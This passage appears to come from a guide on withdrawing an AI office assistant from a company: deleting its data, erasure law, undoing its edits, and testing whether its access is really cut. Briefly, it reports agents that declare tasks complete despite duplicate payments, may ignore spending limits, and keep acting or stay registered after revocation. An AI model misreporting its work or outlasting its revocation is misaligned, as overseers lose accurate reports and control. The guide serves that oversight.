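If the invented company deletes 1% of its files, a summary based on 4 files has a 96% chance of surviving, and one based on 100 files has a 37% chance. In the tests, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 73% of the memories when the model wrote them from whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it wrote them from four messages at a time. The model can rewrite the lost memories from the remaining material, with another call for each affected session.

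Destroying a key fails if a copy of it survives. Anyone with a backup that contains the master secret can decrypt the rest, so the keys need separate storage that is excluded from ordinary backups. Deleting a key also may not erase it. Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting embeddings and discarding the key, but they note that an ordinary delete command in the database SQLite can leave the key recoverable from the disk. Destroying a key also doesn't affect text that had already left the system, or anything a model has learned from that text.

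### What unlearning can show about trained weights

If the company uses a business plan, the contract probably never entered a training set, because OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' content by default. An employee's personal account is riskier. OpenAI doesn't train on data taken directly from a connected Google app, but if the employee has left model training on, it may train on any of that data that appears in ChatGPT's response. An answer that quotes the discount could end up in training data. Anthropic has a similar exception for personal accounts.

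Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and no single one of them contains the contract. Machine unlearning tries to remove the contract's influence. Let *A*(*D*) be the model that a developer gets by training on data *D*, and *D*_f the part to forget. An unlearning procedure *U* succeeds if:

*U*(*A*(*D*), *D*_f) ≈ *A*(*D* \ *D*_f)

After unlearning, a model should be statistically indistinguishable from one that never saw the deleted data. Retraining without that data is certain to achieve this. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) reduces the retraining by dividing the data into parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model. With 20 equal parts, the developer repeats about a twentieth of the training. But developers normally train a large language model as a single model, and they won't repeat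 months of work for one contract.

Approximate methods adjust the existing weights instead, and they may hide knowledge without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues examined methods designed to keep the model useful. On average, the treated models retained 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. When the team rounded the weights to 4 bits, a routine way to shrink a model, the figure rose to 83%.

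Unlearning has failed if the model recites the buyer's mobile number in a test, but a model that passes might still reveal the number in response to another prompt. Inspecting the weights doesn't settle the question either, because Thudi and colleagues showed in 2022 that a developer could reach the same weights with or without a particular record. Any proof therefore has to come from the training process. The invented company should ask for evidence that the contract never entered training, which a supplier can provide much more easily than evidence that a model has forgotten it.

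### The right to erasure

The company may also have a legal duty to delete. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people require an organization to erase their personal data without undue delay on certain grounds, such as when the organization no longer needs the data or the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on. The buyer could use this right to have the name and mobile number in the contract erased. The discount is information about a company, so the invented company has to rely on its agreement with the supplier to get that deleted.

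Article 17 doesn't apply where an organization needs the data for one of these purposes:

- freedom of expression and information
- a legal obligation under EU or national law, or a public task
- public health
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would seriously impair them
- making or defending legal claims

Each exception covers only what is necessary for its purpose. Tax law may require the company to keep the contract for years, but it is unlikely to require a second copy in an AI supplier's index.

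Under Article 19, the company must also tell every recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the buyer asks who the recipients were, the company must answer, so it needs to know which outside services its assistant used. This is another reason to complete that row of the channel list. The company normally has one month to tell the buyer what it has done, and a supplier that takes 30 days to delete a chat uses up all of that time. The company can extend the deadline by two months for complex requests.

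When a whole integration ends, Article 28 is often more useful because nobody has to make an individual request. It requires a supplier that handles personal data on the company's behalf to have a contract under which it deletes or returns all of that data when the service ends, as the company chooses. The supplier must also delete existing copies unless EU or national law requires it to keep them. The company should state its choice in writing on the day it disconnects.

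The GDPR doesn't mention backups. The UK's data protection regulator, which applies a very similar right to erasure, has advised that data may stay in a backup until the organization overwrites it on schedule. In the meantime, the organization must put the data "beyond use" and explain this to the person who asked for its deletion.

### Court orders to preserve data

A court can override a deletion policy. On May 13, 2025, a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the chats as possible evidence. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI said the order didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or API customers with zero-data-retention agreements.

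OpenAI's duty to keep new material ended on September 26, 2025, but the company still had to hold some of what it had saved since April. A user who deleted a chat in late May, expecting it to disappear within 30 days, could not stop OpenAI from keeping it. In June 2026, OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?* still warned that "recent legal developments" might affect retention.

A US court order to keep chats is hard to reconcile with the GDPR. The exception to the duty to delete for legal obligations covers only EU and member-state law, so a supplier would probably have to rely on the exception for legal claims, which allows it to keep only the data a claim requires. Keeping millions of unrelated chats is much harder to justify on that basis than keeping a few relevant ones.

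The company's own lawyers can also stop a deletion. In Microsoft 365, a litigation hold on a mailbox suspends permanent deletion of the Copilot messages stored in it. Before deleting anything, the company should check whether a dispute is under way or likely. If the customer is suing over the contract, deleting the assistant's chats about that contract could amount to destroying evidence.

### Erasure against undo

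The company also has its own copies in the day-0 export of its customer database and the old values saved at each edit. It needs these to restore the earlier state, but they contain personal data that a customer can ask it to erase.

Suppose a customer asks for erasure on day 60, and the company deletes the customer's record. On day 90 it restores records from the day-0 copy, and the deleted record comes back. So the company needs a list of the customer numbers whose records it has erased, and somebody has to delete those records again after every restore. The list should contain nothing else about those customers.

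There are three main ways to limit what the undo data holds:

| Method | What the company can undo | When an erased customer's old data goes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed retention period | Everything, until the period ends | When the period ends | Errors found later are permanent |
| Separate key for each customer | Everything except erased customers' records | When the company destroys the key | Losing a key by accident also erases the customer |
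| Log without content | Nothing by itself | There is little to erase | It shows which field changed but not the old value |

The difficulty with a fixed period is choosing its length. Suppose that half of the remaining errors are discovered every 10 days. After 30 days, 12.5% are still undiscovered, compared with 1.6% after 60 days and 0.2% after 90. The first 30-day extension allows far more errors to be found than the second, but each keeps personal data for another month.

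The retention period for old values should start when the company disconnects the assistant, or when it finishes checking the restored records. If the company instead deletes each old value 30 days after the edit, then by day 90 it has lost the old values for everything the assistant changed in the first 60 days. If the edits were evenly spread, that is about 267 of the 400.

A separate key for each customer works best for individual requests. Each key is 32 bytes, so keys for all 20,000 customers need only 640 KB. The company has to encrypt the old values and the full copy this way from the beginning, because an unencrypted export from day 0 would still be readable after the keys were deleted.

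A log doesn't need to store content if another system holds the old value, as with a file service that keeps earlier versions. Some developers store a fingerprint of the old value instead, which is a short code calculated from it. This doesn't make the value anonymous, because an attacker can use the fingerprint to check guesses. If only the last eight digits of a mobile number are unknown, an ordinary computer can quickly try all 100 million possibilities.

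The invented company could use separate encryption keys for its customer records and, for files and mail, keep logs that leave out the content. As soon as the company has exported any old values from the index, chats and memories, it should tell the supplier to delete them. It should keep its own undo data until somebody has checked the restored records. After that, it can destroy the remaining keys on a date set in advance.

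## Restoring the earlier state

By day 90, the invented company has disconnected its assistant. The company still has a copy of the customer database from day 0 and the old value of each field the assistant changed. Loading the day-0 copy would be the quickest way to undo the assistant's 400 edits, but it would also delete every customer added since day 0 and discard employees' changes to 3,000 other records.

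Undoing only the assistant's edits preserves later work, but it is harder than restoring the old data because people and software build on the altered data. *AI Resilience Part 5*, a blog post by the backup vendor HYCU, gives the example of an agent that wrongly downgrades an important sales opportunity. The quarterly forecast recalculates, and another system reassigns staff. The sales team notices an hour later, after the account manager has added news of a customer meeting to the record. Restoring the old record may erase that news, while correcting only the opportunity may leave the forecast and staffing plan wrong.

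Programmers call the alternative selective undo. *Baseline* (Edwards and Petricek, 2025) describes the goal as the state that would exist if the unwanted change had never happened but every later change still had. The company should also keep correct edits, such as the billing address update that a salesperson asked the assistant to make. For simplicity, the example below treats all 400 edits as unwanted.

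### A procedure for selective restoration

1. List every change the integration made.
2. Find the records, reports and decisions that depend on those changes.
3. Undo the changes in reverse order, starting with the most recent.
4. Keep the edits that other people made afterwards.
5. Check that the result satisfies the rules for the data, such as every invoice belonging to an existing customer.

The assistant's own log is rarely enough to compile the list of changes. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent whose undo log covers only file operations made through the agent's own tools. The invented company's log also misses some changes, because two employees let the assistant work in their browsers. So the company should also compare the day-0 copy with the current database and look for changed fields that the log doesn't account for and no employee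 can explain.

Finding what depends on a change is harder. Suppose the assistant wrongly moved a customer into the "premium" group, and the billing software then gave 10% off two orders. A database method called Delete and Rederive would remove both discounts, then restore any that had another justification. If one order also had a valid promotional code for 10% off, it would get its discount back. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) cites this method as a precedent for repairing agents' work. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) includes a similar check in a method for repairing agents' memories, so that the repair keeps conclusions that have independent support.

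Both methods need a record of what depends on what, and such records have gaps. *When Facts Change, Which Decisions Break?* (2026) found that tracing an agent's steps reduces the amount of work to review, but can miss options the agent never looked at. For example, if the assistant wrongly moved a large customer out of the northern region, a later list of the ten largest northern customers would omit that customer, and nothing in the list would refer to the record that caused the error.

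In a survey of self-modifying agents, Chen and colleagues conclude that a recovery covers only the dependent items that somebody has found. They recommend stating which items the recovery repaired and tested, which it still cannot reach, and what uncertainty prevents a broader guarantee.

The order in which the company restores old values matters when the assistant changed the same field twice. Suppose the assistant changed a customer's payment terms from 30 days to 60, and later from 60 to 90. The saved old values are 30 and 60. The company should undo the later change first, writing 60 and then 30, because the opposite order would leave the terms at 60 days.

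### The 400 records

Whether software can restore a record depends on what people did to it after the assistant's edit:

| Records | Later edits | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 | None | The assistant changed payment terms from 30 days to 60 | Software writes back 30 days |
| 35 | In other fields | The assistant changed the city from Lyon to Paris, and an employee later changed the phone number | Software restores Lyon and keeps the new phone number |
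| 25 | In the same field | The assistant changed a credit limit from $5,000 to $50,000, and an employee later raised it by 10% to $55,000 | A person decides |

Edwards and Petricek's system would settle the last group automatically by letting the later edit win. That is reasonable if the employee entered a new value without relying on the old one. In the credit limit example, however, keeping $55,000 preserves nearly all of the assistant's error, while restoring $5,000 discards the employee's increase. The right figure is probably $5,500, but the database stores only the result, not the employee's intention to add 10%, so somebody has to ask the employee. At five minutes each, the 25 decisions would take about two hours.

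Software should sort the records by their edit history, because comparing values won't show whether an employee has confirmed them. If an employee checked the assistant's value with the customer and saved it again, that record belongs in the last group even though the value hasn't changed.

The rules check will probably move some of the 35 records into the last group too. Suppose an employee saw "Paris" and corrected the postcode to match. The edits are in different fields, so the software restores Lyon but keeps the Paris postcode, and the address is now wrong even though each step followed the procedure. A rule that compares cities with postcodes would catch this, so the company should restore a test copy first and run its checks there.

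On the live database, the software should write an old value only if the field hasn't changed since the test. Otherwise it could overwrite an edit an employee made a minute earlier. The company should also switch off automatic notices, or hundreds of customers may receive an email saying their details have changed.

### Eight anomalies outside the company's control

The company can restore its customer database because it controls the data, but reversing payments, bookings and messages depends on other organizations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with €1,500 to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent cancels the hotel. The trip does not go ahead, and the traveller cannot get a refund for the flight.

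Trofimov and Novikov list eight such anomalies:

| Anomaly | Example | What would help prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The agent gets no reply to a payment and pays again, and both payments go through | A service that recognizes repeated requests |
| Missing effect | The agent gets no reply, assumes the payment worked and closes an unpaid order | A reliable way to check the outcome |
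| Orphaned compensation | The agent gets no reply and issues a refund without knowing whether anybody paid | Checking the outcome before refunding |
| Uncompensated residue | The agent cancels the trip but can't get a refund for the flight | A booking that the agent can hold or fully cancel |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out, and then a manager rejects the candidate | Holding the letter until approval |
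| Contaminated effect | Invitations name a meeting room that another part of the task then gives up | Tracking which actions rely on which |
| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible updates to the same document | A program that puts the updates in order |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer before the company withdraws it | Controlling who can see the offer, and when |

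The first three all begin with the agent not knowing whether the payment went through. Repeating the payment, assuming it succeeded, or refunding it can each be wrong. The agent can wait, but then the task stays unfinished.

With uncompensated residue, the company knows what is left over and can record the cost. Phantom compensation is harder to deal with because the compensation itself succeeds. The company withdraws its offer and the supplier acknowledges the withdrawal, but the supplier has already bought materials. The company didn't make that purchase through a tool call, so it has no action of its own to reverse.

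Trofimov and Novikov argue that no software running above the tools can rule out all of these problems without support from the tools. They haven't formally proved this, or that their list is complete, but their examples show why a full rollback can't be guaranteed.

Current tools offer little of this help in a standard form. MCP lets a developer label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or connected to the outside world, but it has no labels for how to check an outcome or cancel an action. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on public servers and found that 26% had no labels at all. The figure is 47% if one publisher, which supplied almost half the tools and labelled all of them, is excluded. The invented company will have to look for this information in each service's documentation.

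### What a timeout leaves unknown

Unknown outcomes usually begin with a timeout, which means only that no reply arrived in time. The agent gets the same error whether the request was lost on the way, the service carried it out but the reply was lost, or the request is still in transit and may take effect later.

An agent can query the service to check whether a change has happened. This reveals a lost reply if the service's records are up to date. But if the records show no payment, the request could be either lost or late. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking can't resolve this without a limit on how late a request can be. Suppose an agent always completes the payment when the original request is lost. To do so, it must resend the request at some point. If the original is only slow and arrives after that point, the agent will have seen the same evidence up to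 then, so it will still resend the request and the customer will pay twice.

If the service guarantees a limit, the agent can wait before checking. Let *t*₀ be the time of the timeout, Δ the longest a request can stay in transit afterwards, and λ the delay before a change shows up in queries. The agent can rely on a query made after:

*t*₀ + Δ + λ

An idempotency key removes the need to wait. The agent attaches this unique label to a request and reuses it when retrying. The service carries out the request at most once per key and answers any retry with the original result. SoundGate, described earlier, does something similar in front of a tool, but a key that the service itself enforces also catches a request that was already in transit.

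Li tested nine models on six simulated services, in 25,930 runs. When the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated the change in 0.5% of cases, because they checked first. When the original request was still in transit, they caused a duplicate 56% of the time. In a separate comparison of four models, offering a key for every change cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Most of the remaining failures with late requests came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key.

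Waiting worked well when the delay was short and predictable. With delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour before checking got 84% of tasks right, compared with 94% when software attached keys automatically. The strongest models made fewer duplicates when they had no way to check (13%, against about 30%), because they asked a human operator instead of trusting a query that couldn't detect late requests. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that the task was complete. The company therefore can't rely on the assistant's reports to find double payments and should check the bank's records.

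By day 90, most of the assistant's timeouts are weeks old, and any late request has almost certainly arrived or expired. The company can usually find out what happened by checking each service's records. Undoing the assistant's actions can create the same uncertainty, because a refund can also time out. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends treating the outcome as unknown until the service provides evidence, rather than retrying blindly. If the evidence shows that the request failed before changing anything, the company can safely send it again. *UndoBench* (2026) found that more complex recovery methods add overhead in such cases without making the result more reliable.

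Some restoring steps, such as setting payment terms to 30 days, are harmless to repeat anyway, whereas refunding $200 twice costs the company $400.

### Choosing what to do from the evidence

When an agent is unsure of the outcome of several steps, it has to decide whether to check, wait, try again, compensate or ask a person. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that makes this decision. It starts with every situation that could explain what the agent has seen, and rules some out after each new reply. A safety check blocks any action that would cause a new violation in even one of the remaining situations, however unlikely. The software certifies a task as complete only if the goal holds in all of them, including after any late requests take effect.

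They then tested whether the planner's suggestions help language models. Two small models each attempted 29 simulated cases twice, once with the planner's suggestions for the next action and once without, for 58 pairs of attempts. The evidence and safety check were the same both times. With suggestions, 30 of the 58 attempts ended in certified completion, compared with 9 without. The models also needed fewer proposals (272 instead of 399) and wrongly declared a task complete less often (76 times instead of 218). Each model that succeeded on a case without suggestions also succeeded on it with them.

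The result shows that good advice helps these models, but not that the advice has to come from an elaborate planner. In a separate test of 37 cases without a language model, the planner and three simpler policies each completed 28. Compared with one of these policies, the planner saved four units of simulated fees out of 192, but took about 9.5 seconds to make its choices instead of 0.14. A company could reasonably start with written rules for checking and waiting.

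Zhu and colleagues also gave the planner more information than a real company would have: a complete list of the ways each simulated service could behave, including the possible delays. Even so, 9 of the 37 cases remained unresolved, and the planner referred 6 of those to a person. In one case, the change had taken effect but the available evidence wasn't enough to prove it.

### Restored data and an agent that remembers

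A company may also want to keep the assistant but undo the bad changes it made in one afternoon. Suppose the company restores a customer's payment terms to 30 days, but the assistant's memory still contains "changed this customer to 60 days". The assistant may quote 60 days to the customer or change the record again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out that the same kind of mismatch, between an agent and its files, can make a recovery unsafe even when it restores each part faithfully.

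Erasing everything the agent learned has a cost too, because it may repeat the mistake. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, try to keep the lesson and discard the outdated facts. Their system saves the agent's surroundings and history before each action, then works like this:

1. A reviewer, which is the same language model with different instructions, examines the agent's progress when the agent asks for a rollback or after a set number of steps. It decides whether the agent should continue.
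2. If not, the model finds the part of the history that probably contains the mistake. From that part, it chooses the latest saved point that avoids the problem, so that the agent loses as little good work as possible.
3. Before restoring that point, the model writes down what the abandoned attempt revealed about the surroundings, what it achieved and why it failed.
4. The software restores the surroundings and the agent's history, but keeps these notes.

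If *s* is the state of the surroundings, *h* the agent's history and *M* its notes, a rollback from step *t* to step *r* changes:

(*sₜ*, *hₜ*, *M*) → (*sᵣ*, *hᵣ*, *M*⁺)

The updated notes, *M*⁺, should contain nothing about the present state, because the rollback has just changed it. For example, they can include "The cupboard contained a candle in an earlier attempt" but not "I am holding the candle".

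Yu and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web searches and other tools. The table gives average success rates across the three:

| Model | Best of five other methods | Rollback with notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 43.9% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.9% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.5% | 76.5% |

In the science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, the full method succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 70.5% for notes without rollback and 69.4% for rollback without notes. With the weakest model, adding notes to rollback raised success by only about one percentage point, so the benefit of notes seems to depend on how well the model can diagnose its own failures.

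A rollback can correctly restore the earlier state and still fail to help if the agent keeps a false note. In one household task, the agent had to put a clean cloth on a countertop. It picked up a hand towel, which left it unable to hold anything else. When it tried to take the cloth, the simulator returned only "Nothing happens", and the agent noted that the cloth could not be picked up. The fourth rollback returned the agent to the beginning with its hand empty, which should have solved the problem. But it still had the false note, and it immediately picked up the towel again. It ran out of steps after nine rollbacks.

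Somebody should therefore read an office assistant's relevant memories after a restore. Memories about the current state of records need deleting or correcting. A lesson such as "check the date of an email before changing payment terms" is worth keeping if it is true. The invented company is removing its assistant altogether, so it can delete all the memories, but it should check them in the same way before passing any to a replacement.

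### What no restore can recover

Yu and colleagues say that restoring a saved state can't retract an email. Somebody at the invented company should read all 25 of the assistant's emails, send corrections where necessary and ask whether customers have already acted on any mistakes. If an email quoted the wrong price and a customer ordered because of it, the company may have to decide whether to honour that price.

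The company also can't take back information that someone has already read, though it can sometimes make that information useless. If the assistant showed a password to the wrong person, changing the password solves most of the problem. There is no similar fix when a customer has learned about another customer's 18% discount, or when employees have read a colleague's salary history.

The company may also have made decisions based on wrong output. For example, a manager may have stopped calling a customer because the assistant had labelled the account inactive, and changing the label back to "active" won't by itself restart the calls. For each wrong record that affected a report or summary, the company should tell the recipients what was wrong and ask what they did as a result.

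Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that such effects are a predictable result of withdrawing AI systems. Frimpong uses "AI debris" for what a system leaves behind in an institution after people stop using it, and divides it into six types:

| Type | Question that identifies it |
|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do outsiders still distrust the organization? |
| Accountability | Can the organization name someone who is responsible for putting things right? |
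| Capability | Could staff do the work competently without the system? |
| Data | Do records still contain the system's classifications? |
| Procedural | Do working routines still assume that the system's output exists? |
| Equity | Are particular people still suffering from its decisions? |

The evidence is much stronger for some types than for others. Frimpong's strongest example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm that treated dual nationality as a sign of possible fraud. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, and the government resigned in January 2021. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognized victims had received compensation. This is good evidence that harm to people, and arguments over who must repair it, can long outlast a system. Officials also made decisions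 in these cases, so not all the harm can be attributed to the algorithm.

The evidence for lingering habits is limited. Frimpong's other case is a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned after finding that it penalized women's applications. Frimpong suggests that the tool's criteria might have continued to influence recruiters, but acknowledges inferring this, because nobody has published a verified account of what happened afterwards. The idea is plausible, and the invented company can easily check for such habits by asking its sales team which rules of thumb came from the assistant.

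Frimpong also proposes a withdrawal protocol, which includes preserving the system's decisions, giving affected people a way to appeal and naming someone responsible for the remaining risks. Frimpong doesn't report any trial of the protocol, concedes that organizations have little incentive to document their own failures, and expects adoption to depend on regulators or large customers requiring it.

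### Delays, spending limits and small batches

Since the company can't recover these losses, it has to limit them while the assistant is still working. A delay gives people time to notice a mistake. Suppose that an outbox holds emails for *t* hours, and that people notice half of the remaining errors every *H* hours. The share of wrong emails that the company can stop is:

1 − 2^(−*t*/*H*)

If *H* is one hour, a two-hour delay stops 75% of the wrong emails. This assumes that somebody checks the outbox; otherwise, the company sends the same wrong emails two hours later.

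For purchases, Trofimov and Novikov describe two other ways to gain time. A quote gives the price without booking anything, and would have shown the travel agent's €1,600 total in time. An expiring hold reserves the room for a limited period, then releases it unless somebody confirms the booking. A hold is especially useful during a disconnection because it ends by itself, even after the company has revoked the assistant's access.

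A daily spending limit caps the direct loss from an error that goes unnoticed. If the assistant can spend at most *S* a day and the error goes unnoticed for *d* days, the direct loss is at most *Sd*. At $200 a day, an error that lasts three days costs at most $600. The service that handles the payments should enforce the limit, because the assistant may not follow an instruction to stay within it. The limit doesn't cover indirect losses, such as losing a customer whose order the assistant cancelled.

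Small batches help when one mistake affects many actions. Suppose all 25 emails quote the same wrong price. If the assistant sends them together, all 25 customers receive the wrong price. If it sends five at a time, with a 70% chance of finding the error in a check after each batch, about seven customers receive it on average. Small batches do not help with unrelated errors. If only one of the 25 emails is wrong, stopping after its batch is too late because the customer has already received it.

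None of these limits can undo a disclosure, so the company also has to restrict what the assistant can read. It could let the assistant open one contract at a time, when an employee asks, instead of indexing all 12,000 files. The assistant would answer questions about old contracts more slowly, but a single mistake would expose far fewer of them.

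## Testing a disconnection

The people who disconnected the assistant will probably believe they succeeded, so a test should convince somebody who wasn't involved, such as an auditor or an employee from another team. That person should be able to run the test from written instructions, without depending on the assistant or its supplier for the results. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar separation, in which one program blocks a connection and an independent one examines a separately collected record of network traffic to see whether the block worked.

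Much of the preparation for the test has to happen before the company disconnects anything. If a service refuses a credential after the disconnection, that is weak evidence that the disconnection worked unless somebody knows the credential was accepted just before.

### Before disconnecting

1. Write down the channels to test, the requests to send and how long to watch for activity. Date the list, so that nobody can later drop a channel that gave an awkward result. The program that Liu and colleagues built to monitor revocations fixes all of this in advance and refuses to end the observation period early.
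2. Plant marked files, emails and customer records. Give each one an unusual phrase, such as "violet anchor 7316", and an invented fact, such as a 31% discount for a customer who doesn't exist. Use contact details that the company controls, in case the assistant writes to the customer.
3. Ask the assistant about each marked item, to confirm that it can find them. Keep the list of items where the assistant can't read it.
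4. Collect the test credentials in the table below, and try every channel while it still works.
5. Export the logs. The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *Decommission* guidance calls for agencies to remove or repurpose an agent's logs when they shut it down, and a tester needs them first.

| Credential | Before | After | What a different result afterwards would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A live one that belongs to the integration | Accepted | Refused | The channel is open |
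| An expired one | Refused | Refused | The service doesn't enforce expiry dates |
| A live one that belongs to another program | Accepted | Accepted | The service is down, or the company has cut off too much |

The last row matters most because a service refuses all clients during an outage. A refusal is therefore evidence of revocation only if another client can still connect.

The company can keep a copy of its own database key for testing, locked away until the test is over. The supplier holds the Google tokens, so an employee has to use a marked file to test them through the assistant before anyone removes the connector. The tester can also note which devices have open browser sessions and try each one later.

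The number of marked files determines how small a failure the test can detect. If the supplier fails to delete a random 10% of the 12,000 indexed files, a test with 30 marked files will miss the failure only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰). If the supplier fails to delete a random 1%, the test will miss it 74% of the time. Deletions may also fail for a whole folder or file type, so the company should spread the marked files across folders and file types.

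### After disconnecting

1. Retry each credential at short intervals until the service refuses it. Try again after the longest token lifetime, and once more at the end of the test.
2. Trigger each webhook by doing whatever it watches for, such as adding a customer. The company should set up one webhook of its own for the same event. If that one sends a message and the database's delivery log shows nothing going to the assistant, the old webhook is closed.
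3. Wait past the next start time of every scheduled job, then check the logs for new activity of any kind. *Safe AI Evaluation* warns that stopping an agent can itself trigger further activity.
4. Try to connect the assistant again from a test account. South points out that an agent whose access somebody has merely revoked may keep its registration and its trusted status with other systems.
5. Search for the marked phrases in chats, memories, shared files and any index the company can still reach. Then ask the assistant about the invented facts, because a summary might keep the 31% discount and lose the phrase.
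6. Compare the restored data with the recorded starting state, field by field.

In their survey of self-modifying agents, Chen and colleagues add cached plans, learned skills and workflow rules to what a rollback should cover. An outside tester usually can't search a supplier's caches or backups, so the report should list them as unsearched.

The comparison in step 6 needs a list of expected values, including those that people had to decide case by case. Somebody should finish this list before the tester looks at the results. The tester should also compare the database just before and just after the restoration. If a field changed but isn't on the list, the restoration itself damaged it.

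### What to measure

Each channel gets one of three results:

- **Closed:** The tester ran the whole test, the comparison credential or webhook worked, and nothing got through the channel.
- **Open:** A service accepted a call, a webhook sent data or a job ran after the company had supposedly closed the channel.
- **Cannot be determined:** Anything else, including a test that nobody ran.

When a disconnection fails at first and later succeeds, the tester can keep the failure on record, for example by writing "open until March 4, closed since". Liu and colleagues' program similarly keeps the record of a violation even if a gateway's late receipt shows that the gateway has since enforced the revocation.

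Three numbers and a list summarize the rest:

- time to the last accepted call = time of that call − time of the request to disconnect
- share of channels closed = channels with evidence of closure / all channels listed
- share of changes restored = changes that now have the expected value / all changes listed
- residue, with an owner for each item

The retries make the first number meaningful. An idle assistant makes no calls, so someone reading its log could conclude that access ended hours before it did.

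### The report on the 40-person company

Suppose the example company asks for the disconnection at 9:00 on day 90 and the tester reports 14 days later. The assistant had added two file-sharing permissions and one mail rule, and had passed work to two outside services.

| Channel | Listed | Closed | Open | Cannot be determined | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal grants | 40 | 38 | 0 | 2 | Google refused requests for 38 accounts, and two employees were on leave |
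| Organization-wide file grant | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Google refused a request for a marked file |
| Database key | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | The database refused the old key |
| Signed-in browsers | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | A session on a home laptop still opens one account |
| Webhooks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | Only the company's own webhook sent anything |
| Scheduled jobs | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | The daily and weekly jobs didn't run, and the monthly one isn't due yet |
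| Outside services | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The courier confirmed closure and its log agrees, but an AI service hasn't replied |
| Added file permissions | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | The outside addresses can't open the files |
| Added mail rule | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | A test email reached only the intended inbox |
| **Total** | **58** | **53** | **1** | **4** | |

The company has evidence that 53 of the 58 channels (91%) are closed. The table is more useful than this percentage, which is misleading because it gives every channel equal weight. If the organization-wide file grant were the only channel still open, the company would score 98% even though the assistant could read all 12,000 files.

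The company deleted the database key at 11:10, and the database last accepted it at 11:24, 2 hours and 24 minutes after the request. The service accounted for only 14 minutes of that delay. But the home laptop still opened an account two weeks later, so the last accepted call for the integration as a whole can't be measured yet.

Of the assistant's 400 edits, 392 (98%) now have the expected value. Five still need an answer from a customer or a former employee, and three restored addresses have the wrong postcode. The 25 emails belong on a separate line.

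| Residue | Owner | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Session on a home laptop | The employee | Sign out of every session, then repeat the test |
| Two untested personal grants | IT manager | Ask the supplier to retry the tokens and send Google's responses |
| Monthly job | The employee who created it | Check the log after the next start time |
| AI service that hasn't replied | Purchasing manager | Get written confirmation and the service's log |
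| Marked phrase in two saved chats | The employee whose chats they are | Delete the chats and search again after 30 days |
| Supplier's backups | Purchasing manager | Get the date on which they expire |
| Eight unresolved customer records | Sales operations manager | Settle each one with the customer |
| 25 sent emails | Sales operations manager | Record which ones needed a correction |

The disconnection failed the test because of the laptop. If the employee signs out and the retest succeeds, the company can say it knows of no open channel, but it can't yet rule out one it doesn't know about.

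### Why "cannot be determined" is not a pass

If the company counted its four undetermined channels as closed, its score would rise from 91% to 98%. Leaving them out of the total would also give about 98% (53 of 54). Either way, the company could improve its score by testing less. A supplier that kept no logs would also look better than one whose logs showed an open channel.

*When Does a Cross-Device Run Justify PASS?* (2026) treats a pending payment as neither a success nor necessarily a failure. It also proposes that an empty list of requirements can never justify a pass, and that a missing event counts as a failure only after a complete observation period. In a disconnection test, if a scheduled job doesn't run, that is the desired result, but it isn't evidence of closure until the job's start time has passed. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) labels the claim that an agent followed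 a policy "undecidable" if the records lack a required field.

In eight test cases, Liu and colleagues compared rules for declaring a revocation complete. A rule that accepted the receiver's stored copy of the revocation as proof gave seven false passes. Requiring a receipt from every gateway still gave five. Their full rule, which also requires evidence that no change got through, gave none. They built the cases from deliberate faults, so the counts aren't failure rates, but they show that a partial check can approve a failed revocation.

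Some companies will never pass because some services can't be checked, and a company can't keep a project open forever over one such text-message service. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) allows a case to end as failed, cancelled or unresolved, but not as fulfilled while a required fact is unknown or in dispute. Similarly, a named manager at the invented company can accept the remaining risk, give a reason and close the project, but the result in the table stays "cannot be determined".

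### What signed evidence adds

Suppose the supplier sends a signed statement that it deleted the index on day 93. The signature shows that somebody with the supplier's key signed those words and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the index is gone. An auditor can check the signature years later without access to the supplier's systems.

Moon Lee's technical note *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) proposes a method for organizing such statements called Bounded Agent Closure. Zhu and Wang describe it as grouping evidence under authority, execution, commitment and operational state, and checking whether the evidence meets a declared specification for closure. At the invented company, these headings might cover the revoked credentials, the cancelled tasks, the courier's booking and the leftover settings. A missing receipt for the booking would then be obvious even if all the credentials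 were in order.

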